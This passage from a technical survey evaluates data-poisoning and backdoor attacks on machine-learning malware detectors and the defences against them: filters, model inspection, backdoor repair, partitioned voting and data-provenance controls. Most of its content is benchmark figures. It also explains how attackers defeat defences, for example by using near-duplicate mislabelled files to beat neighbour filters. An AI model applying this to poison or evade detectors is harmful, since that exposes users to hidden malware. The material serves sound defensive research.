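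In a time-ordered test, ordinary drift can look like poisoning. In the tests by Herzog and colleagues, every detector's F1 fell by 0.81 to 1.61 points a month without any attack, despite monthly retraining. The best detector averaged only 43.5%. On three older datasets, the decline was small or absent. A poisoning study therefore needs to compare the poisoned detector with a clean one trained and retrained on the same dates, so that the difference between them shows the effect of the attack.

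*SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each test month. The curve plots precision against the detection rate at every threshold, so the area under it cannot show whether the threshold in use still keeps false alarms under its limit. That limit needs its own check. In Canale's results on BODMAS, a collection of dated Windows files, the AUC never dropped below 0.9986, but a threshold meant to allow 0.1% false positives allowed up to 0.62%. The detector caught 97% to 99% of malware from families it had seen in training and 70% to 96% from new ones.

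### How many files a family check needs

Suppose a detector misses a share m of a malware family. The chance that it catches all n test files from that family is (1 − m)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

A perfect result on a few files therefore proves little. The last column shows how many malware files a random test set would need in order to include that many from a family that makes up 0.05% of malware.

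| Files tested, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate | Malware needed in a random test set |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 10,000 |
| 20 | 14% | 40,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 200,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 600,000 |

Lan and colleagues had 196 malware families with 100 to 114 apps each, and used a fifth of the apps for testing. With only about 20 test apps per family, a classifier could catch them all and still have a true miss rate of 14% for that family. Testers have to collect files from rare families deliberately rather than rely on a random sample. *Beyond the TESSERACT* acknowledges that its method of shrinking a dataset may leave too few files from rare families.

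Checking 300 files by hand is feasible if analysts only need to decide whether each one is malicious. One analyst would need about four days at the rate of 80 files a day that Amalapuram and colleagues cite. Characterising all 300 would take 3,000 hours, based on the earlier estimate of ten hours per malicious program.

A large drop in detection is much easier to find. If poisoning makes the detector miss half of a family, a sample of five files from that family has a 97% chance of including at least one miss. Testing a few files from each of many families can therefore reveal a successful targeted attack, if the attacker's family is among them.

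One family's score can drop without an attack, so an analyst still has to find out why it fell. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), accuracy stayed near 98% for four families but fell to 60% in the middle of the year for a fifth, wacatac, although there was no attack.

### Triggers that the tester does not have

Every metric above is computed from scores and labels, and a perfect backdoor changes neither on files without the trigger. No test on such files can reveal it, however many files the test includes. Real backdoors also change the scores of these files slightly, but in the main experiment by Severi and colleagues, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs.

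A researcher who has the trigger can measure the attack success rate, but should compare it with results from a clean detector and with results for the same malware without the trigger. In Dahme's backdoor test, the poisoned model mistook 94.87% of trucks for cars whether or not the recordings carried the trigger. The false labels caused all the damage, but the success rate with the trigger alone would have suggested a working backdoor.

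The success rate also depends on the threshold, as it did in the attack on TikTok, so a study should report it with the false positive rate.

### What to report

*EXE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Windows detectors, fixes the false positive rate at 1% and gives separate scores for initial performance, performance over time, resistance to altered malware and the resources needed to run the model. Separate scores are also useful for measuring poisoning, because a single total could hide the damage. The following set of metrics covers both kinds of attack.

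| | Poisoning study | Deployed detector |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Clean and poisoned detectors at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, with the variation between runs | Monthly, at the threshold in use, with the measured false positive rate |
| Precision and cost | At several base rates and cost ratios | At the organisation's own base rate and costs |
| Malware families | The targeted family and the others, with the number of files tested | The most harmful families, with an upper bound on each miss rate |
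| Attack success | Both detectors, with and without the trigger, at each threshold | Tests with known triggers only |
| Test files | Newer than the training files, with labels the attacker could not influence | New files and a fixed set that analysts have checked |
| Changed verdicts | Files on which the clean and poisoned detectors disagree | Files on which the old and new versions disagree |

Changed verdicts are probably the easiest item for a vendor to add, because analysts need to label only the files on which the two versions disagree. In the example with corrupted test labels, they would examine 100 files instead of 10,000 and find that all 100 were malware. The comparison works only if the older version is clean and the test set contains some of the affected malware.

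## How well do defences work, and what do they cost in detection?

Defences tend to stop the attack their designers had in mind and do much less against others. Deleting suspicious training files can completely remove a conspicuous backdoor, but it barely weakened an attack that relied on false antivirus labels. A defence can also do more harm than an attack. In one test without poisoning, a filter cut the share of malware detected from 66.8% to 18.5%. Voting among many models gives a mathematical guarantee, but only against a small number of poisoned files. Controls on where training files come from would act earlier, but researchers have hardly tested them against poisoning.

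To judge a defence, we need to know how often the attack still succeeds and how much ordinary malware the defended detector misses at the same false positive rate. Of the studies below, only the AndroVenom experiments report both figures in this form.

### Filters and what they assume

A filter deletes suspicious files from the training set, and the vendor then trains the detector again. A nearest-neighbour filter finds the k training files most similar to each file and deletes the file if most of them carry the opposite label. Loss-based filtering deletes the files whose labels the model fits worst. Spectral signatures, a method from image recognition, uses the model's internal representation f(x) of each file. For each class, it computes the average μ and the direction v in which the class varies most, then gives every file the score

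((f(x) − μ) · v)²

The files with the highest scores lie furthest from the average in that direction, and the filter deletes them.

All these methods depend on poisoned files looking unusual. A file mislabelled at random usually does, because the similar files around it are correctly labelled. An attacker can remove this contrast by adding several similar files with the same false label. With k = 11, seven near-identical files can defeat a neighbour filter, because the other six make up a majority of each file's eleven neighbours. Repetition also weakens loss-based filtering, because the model learns to fit the false label and the loss on those files becomes small.

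### A neighbour filter on Android apps

Lan and colleagues applied a nearest-neighbour filter to the five detectors in the AndroVenom experiments. They also ran it on clean training data, which shows how much the filter reduces detection when there is no attack. The table gives detection rates in percent.

| Model | 0.1% FPR, no filter | 3 neighbours | 11 neighbours | 1% FPR, no filter | 3 neighbours | 11 neighbours |
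|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Drebin | 57.0 | 62.9 | 60.8 | 92.5 | 92.3 | 89.1 |
| Boosted trees, Drebin | 88.2 | 85.3 | 72.6 | 96.6 | 95.6 | 93.3 |
| Neural network, Drebin | 51.9 | 58.8 | 57.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 | 90.1 |
| Random forest, MaMaDroid | 58.9 | 35.3 | 12.1 | 85.4 | 81.1 | 70.1 |
| Random forest, MalScan | 66.8 | 18.5 | 14.3 | 88.6 | 85.1 | 78.6 |

At the 0.1% limit, the gains for the linear model and the neural network are about the size of the variation between runs or smaller. The losses for the random forests are much larger. Out of 10,000 malicious apps, the forest with MalScan features would miss 8,150 after filtering with 3 neighbours, up from 3,320. This 48.3-point drop in detection is about four times the 11.6-point reduction from poisoning 20% of the training set for the same type of detector.

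The filter probably deleted correctly labelled apps that resemble the other class, such as malware hidden in a copy of a popular app. Those examples matter most when a detector has to separate malware from the highest-scoring benign apps. This would explain why the losses were much smaller at a 1% false positive rate.

The filter did not stop the attack on TikTok either. With 100 falsely labelled variants in the training data and a 1% false positive rate, all five detectors still flagged the real app in 90% to 100% of runs. The neural network's rate of flagging it rose from 70% to 100%. With the false positive rate limited to 0.1%, filtering with 11 neighbours cut the attack's success rate against both random forests from 100% to zero. But those forests then detected only 9.2% and 12.7% of malware, so they were unlikely to flag a harmless app anyway.

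With 10% general poisoning and 11 neighbours, the filter raised the neural network's detection rate at the 0.1% limit by about 20 points but lowered the boosted trees' rate by about 20 points.

A vendor pays for a filter all the time but benefits only if someone attacks. Suppose a filter adds m misses, and an attack with probability P would hide n files. Even if the filter stops the attack completely, it reduces the expected harm only if

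P × n × H > m × C_FN

where H is the harm from one hidden file and C_FN is the cost of an ordinary miss. Take an attack that would hide 5 of 10,000 malicious files and has a probability of 10%. A filter that adds 4,830 misses is then worthwhile only if a hidden file does 9,660 times as much harm as an ordinary miss. If the filter costs one percentage point of detection, or 100 misses, the required ratio falls to 200.

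### Filters against backdoors

Filters can work well when the poisoned files share a conspicuous trigger. The researchers who designed the first clean-label backdoor for malware detectors tried three filters against it. They ran each filter on only the 32 features that mattered most to the model, assuming the attacker would choose the trigger from these. One filter was an isolation forest, which picks out files that a few random splits can separate from the rest. Another grouped files into dense clusters, and the third used spectral signatures.

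The table shows the results for boosted trees after the attacker had poisoned 6,000 files, or 1% of the training set.

| Trigger | Filter | Poisoned files deleted | Other benign files deleted | Trigger-carrying malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | None | 0 | 0 | 55.8% |
| Conspicuous | Clustering | 3,372 | 93,430 | 70.6% |
| Conspicuous | Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 66.8% |
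| Conspicuous | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 99.2% |
| Less conspicuous | None | 0 | 0 | 83.2% |
| Less conspicuous | Clustering | 1,607 | 115,282 | 84.3% |
| Less conspicuous | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 79.3% |
| Less conspicuous | Isolation forest | 204 | 8,927 | 83.7% |

The isolation forest found every file with the conspicuous trigger and deleted about 4% of the other benign files. When it used all the features instead of 32, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files. Spectral signatures deleted 15% of the benign files and 16% of the poisoned ones, hardly better than deleting files at random. No filter worked against the less conspicuous trigger, though that trigger hid much less malware even without filtering. The results don't include the detection rate for ordinary malware after these deletions.

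*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) presents a more elaborate filter that needs no trusted data. A clean-label attacker poisons only benign files, so the method treats all the malware in the training set as clean. It reduces each file to its most important features (16 of about 2,300 for Windows programs) and groups the benign files into clusters. Poisoned files share the trigger's feature values, so they tend to fall into a few small clusters, while the largest cluster is probably clean.

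The method trains a model on the largest cluster and the malware, then measures the model's loss on every other cluster. It accepts the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss, trains again, and repeats until it has accepted 80% of the clusters. The vendor can delete the files in the remaining clusters or patch them by replacing their most important features with values from accepted files.

In tests on botnet traffic, deleting the suspicious clusters kept attack success rates between 0% and 6.45%. Average F1 scores ranged from 86% to 97% across tests, and average false positive rates from 0.02% to 0.21%. For boosted trees, patching allowed attack success rates of up to 11% but gave F1 scores of 91% to 95% and a false positive rate of at most 0.08%. Severi and colleagues report that the method reduces attack success by up to 90% across botnet traffic and Windows malware.

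Deleting whole clusters harms unusual files most, because rare but legitimate software can also form small clusters with a high loss. The method would not remove files with AndroVenom-style spoofed labels, because they are labelled malicious and it treats all files with that label as unpoisoned. It might catch malware falsely labelled benign, because a model trained on unpoisoned files should have a high loss on it, but the researchers tested only clean-label backdoors.

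### False antivirus labels

Yang and colleagues tested six defences against Bi-Iocane, their attack that works through false antivirus labels, at its strongest setting of 100 altered copies of each target. Two of the defences, Beatrix and SCAn, search the model's internal representation for abnormal patterns. Sphere and slab filtering deletes files that lie too far from the centre of their class. The table gives the average attack success rate across eight detectors.

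| Defence | Labels from 13 engines | Labels from Microsoft Defender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 97.9% |
| Spectral signatures | 86.7% | 93.1% |
| Sphere and slab filtering | 86.2% | 90.4% |
| Beatrix | 83.1% | 88.8% |
| Loss-based filtering | 82.1% | 88.5% |
| SCAn | 84.3% | 92.5% |
| Voting among five models | 86.4% | 88.9% |

Each of the five filters deleted the most suspicious 5% of each class. The poison made up 3.7% of the training set, split about equally between the classes, so a perfect filter could have removed all of it. Loss-based filtering achieved the best result for a single detector, cutting the attack's success rate against one image-based detector from 100% to 55%. In several other cases, the attack succeeded more often with a defence than without one.

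Yang and colleagues attribute these failures to the poisoned files' close resemblance to normal training data. They report only attack success for the defended detectors, so the defences' effect on missed malware is unknown.

A filter may also fail because it relies on a model that has already learned the false labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) tested this on images, with 3% of the training labels falsified. It used the same neighbour test throughout and changed only the representation used to measure similarity. For one pair of classes, the AUC for separating false labels from correct ones was 0.546 in the poisoned model's representation, barely better than chance, and 0.967 in the representation of a network trained without those labels.

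Their best filter used that independent representation to compare each image with the average of its class. On another pair of classes, it cut attack success from 99.7% to 0.2% by deleting 6% of the images. On the pair where the poisoned representation had failed, it cut success only from 94.7% to 24.3%. When an attacker who knew how the filter worked chose false labels to evade it, the filter found just 1.4% of them. Dey and Islam also found that a filter with a better AUC sometimes left a more vulnerable model after retraining, so a high score for finding poison is not enough to show that a defence works.

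An independent representation is probably not enough to protect malware classifiers. AndroVenom's alterations leave the tested features unchanged, and the random forests have no learned representation for false labels to distort. The neighbour filter still failed, because the poisoned variants were so similar that they were one another's neighbours and had matching false labels.

### Inspecting a finished model

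A customer who buys a detector usually cannot filter the data it was trained on, but may be able to test the model for backdoors. One method, MNTD, trains thousands of models, half of them with random backdoors, and then trains another classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their outputs on selected inputs.

The Jigsaw Puzzle paper, which introduces a backdoor that hides one chosen malware family, tested MNTD with 2,304 models of each kind. MNTD's AUC was 0.919 against the earlier clean-label backdoor on EMBER. On Android, its AUC was 0.960 against a backdoor that hides any malware with the trigger, but between 0.518 and 0.545, close to guessing, against three versions of Jigsaw Puzzle. MNTD trains on models whose backdoors work for all malware, which prepares it poorly for a backdoor that works for a single family.

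The EMBER result may also overstate how well MNTD works. MNTD was given information about which features an attacker could change, and the poisoning rate was 4%, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% for Jigsaw Puzzle. Inspection does not change the detection rate of a model that passes, but a false alarm from the inspection can make a customer reject an unpoisoned detector.

STRIP, another method the same researchers tested, inspects individual files. It mixes a file's features with those of 100 clean files and checks whether the verdict stays the same, as it should if a trigger determines the verdict. At a setting that wrongly rejected 15% of clean files, which is more than any antivirus vendor could accept, STRIP still missed about a third of the files with a general trigger and about nine in ten of those with a Jigsaw Puzzle trigger.

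### Repairing a trained detector

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, propose a way to remove a backdoor from a neural network without its full training data. The method, post-training backdoor purification, needs a small set of clean, correctly labelled files. The owner first trains a new network on these files while making its layers behave like those of the suspect network. The training minimises

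classification loss + α × difference between the layers' outputs

The difference is computed from the mean and variance of each layer's outputs in the two networks, and α sets its importance. The method marks the weights with the largest gradients in this process as likely parts of the backdoor.

The owner then adds random noise to the suspect network and trains it further on the clean files. In every other round, an extra step moves the marked weights in the opposite direction from normal training, so that the network loses the planted rule. Ordinary training in between limits the harm to other verdicts.

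Nguyen and colleagues tested the repair on the earlier clean-label backdoor, using EMBER, and on Jigsaw Puzzle, using Android apps. They used 10% of the training data as the clean set.

| Data | Poisoning rate | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 0.5% | 99.2% | 17.8% | 99.0% | 96.6% |
| EMBER | 5% | 99.4% | 17.6% | 99.0% | 96.4% |
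| Android | 0.5% | 82.9% | 3.8% | 98.5% | 96.8% |
| Android | 1% | 99.9% | 13.3% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Android | 5% | 99.7% | 0.9% | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Five other methods of further training left attack success above 99% on EMBER. On Android, two of them cut attack success to below 0.1% at a poisoning rate of 2%, with almost no loss of accuracy, but they did little at rates of 0.5% and 1%.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to false alarms. Half of EMBER's test files are benign, so a 2.4-point drop in accuracy would raise the false positive rate by about 4.9 points. Under the Oak Ridge assumptions, that would cost as much as losing about 15 points of detection. A vendor could raise the threshold to avoid the false alarms, but the study does not report how much malware the detector would then miss. On Android, more training on the clean files recovered up to 1.4 points of accuracy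 and kept attack success below 9%.

The EMBER result is also weak evidence that the method removes backdoors. The trigger fooled an unpoisoned network up to 90% of the time, so most of what the repair corrected was ordinary evasion. A network that flagged more files would show some of the same improvement. The Android result is more convincing, because the trigger hardly ever fooled an unpoisoned network there. However, the lowest poisoning rate tested was 0.5%, and the Jigsaw Puzzle attack can work at 0.1%. The repair also works only on neural networks, so it cannot fix boosted trees.

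The repair still worked on Android with 983 clean files, or 1% of the training data. An analyst checking 80 files a day could check that many in about 12 working days, but would need 750 to check 60,000 files, a tenth of EMBER's labelled training set.

Other repairs may need more clean data. Severi and colleagues tried one called Selective Amnesia, which trains a network on random labels until it forgets the backdoor and then retrains it on clean data. On botnet traffic, a clean set equal to 1% of the training data did not prevent the attack, while a 5% set reduced the attack's success rate from about 65% to 30%.

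### Voting with a guarantee

The defences above are not guaranteed to work against untested attacks. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) guarantees that a file's verdict will stay the same if the number of poisoned training files is small enough, however the attacker designs them. The vendor splits the training set into k separate parts, assigning each file by a rule that depends only on that file, then trains one model on each part and takes a vote among the models. Adding or removing one training file changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

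Suppose seven of nine models call a file malicious and two call it benign. Two poisoned files could change the vote to 5–4, which is still a malicious verdict, but three could reverse it. With an odd number of models, a verdict of a votes to b is safe against

(a − b − 1) / 2

poisoned files. Even a unanimous verdict is safe against only (k − 1) / 2. To guarantee a verdict against 6,000 poisoned files, or 1% of EMBER's labelled training set, a vendor would need at least 12,001 models, each trained on about 50 files.

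Dividing the training data among models that vote makes each model worse, because each has less data to learn from. Severi and colleagues cite a result on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, in which 250 models could guarantee the verdict on only half of the images if nine training images were added or deleted. AndroVenom gives a rough idea of how much malware detection falls with less data. At a 1% false positive rate, boosted trees trained on about 33,000 apps without poisoning detected 96.5% of malware, but with 800 apps they detected 79.0%. The linear model's rate fell from 92.4% to 66.6%. Dividing the larger training set among 41 models would leave each with about 800 apps. Voting would probably recover some of the lost detection, but these experiments did not test how much.

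A strict limit on false alarms also weakens the protection. Suppose 35 of the 41 models flag a piece of malware. If 21 votes are enough for a detection, an attacker has to change 15 votes to hide the file. If the vendor limits false alarms by requiring 33 votes, the attacker has to change only three.

Voting is therefore better suited to small targeted attacks. If 41 models voted 26–15 that TikTok was benign, the verdict would be safe against the five poisoned variants that fooled most of the AndroVenom detectors. But the test against Bi-Iocane used only five models, and a five-model vote is guaranteed to withstand at most two poisoned files. With 100 copies of each target, each model received about 20, and the share of poison in its data stayed roughly the same. This would explain why voting reduced attack success only from 92.1% to 86.4%.

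### Controls on the data

A vendor can also try to keep poisoned files out of the training set or limit their influence. Most of the evidence for these controls comes from uses other than malware classification.

| Control | Main purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record where each file came from | Find and remove files from a bad source | Proposed |
| Limit near-duplicates | Reduce the influence of many similar poisoned files | Proposed |
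| Compare similar files with opposite labels | Find false labels | Proposed |
| Rescan files later | Correct early antivirus mistakes | Tested on ordinary errors |
| Run disputed files | Check labels against behaviour | Tested on uncertain files, not on poisoned ones |
| Keep a trusted reference set | Repair models and set thresholds | Tested for repair |
| Recognise original software by its digital signature | Prevent false alarms on known programs | Proposed |

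Yang and colleagues recommend keeping public submissions separate from trusted internal collections and recording the source of every file. A vendor could then remove files from a suspect source and retrain, or compare the detector with one trained without public submissions. The closest thing to field evidence is AVG's report that waves of bad samples stopped after it introduced special filters, but the report does not establish why.

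They also suggest limiting the number or training weight of very similar files. The limit would have to be strict, because in their experiments five copies per target hid about half of the chosen malware. But a limit that strict might discard useful examples, since real malware families also contain many similar files.

Lan and colleagues suggest looking for files with nearly identical features but conflicting labels. This should work against AndroVenom if the training set also contains the original app. An attacker could avoid the check by altering apps that the vendor has not collected.

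Later scans corrected many early misses in EMBER2024, but a label induced by an attacker may persist because the engines can keep matching the planted pattern. Waiting for later scans also makes the training data older.

The sandbox that Massidda and colleagues tested wrongly flagged most harmless uncertain apps when it ran automatically. It could therefore easily confirm a false malware label on a spoofed but harmless app, even though running the app should reveal no harmful behaviour. It could also wrongly confirm that malware is harmless, because Bi-Iocane's altered malware copies do not need to work, and a copy that fails to run may look harmless.

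Digital signatures offer narrower protection. Altering an Android app invalidates its developer's signature, so Lan and colleagues suggest that antivirus companies keep a list of legitimate apps and their original signatures. A detector could then clear the real TikTok even if poisoning had raised its malware score. The list would not help with unknown programs or catch malware that a poisoned detector misses.
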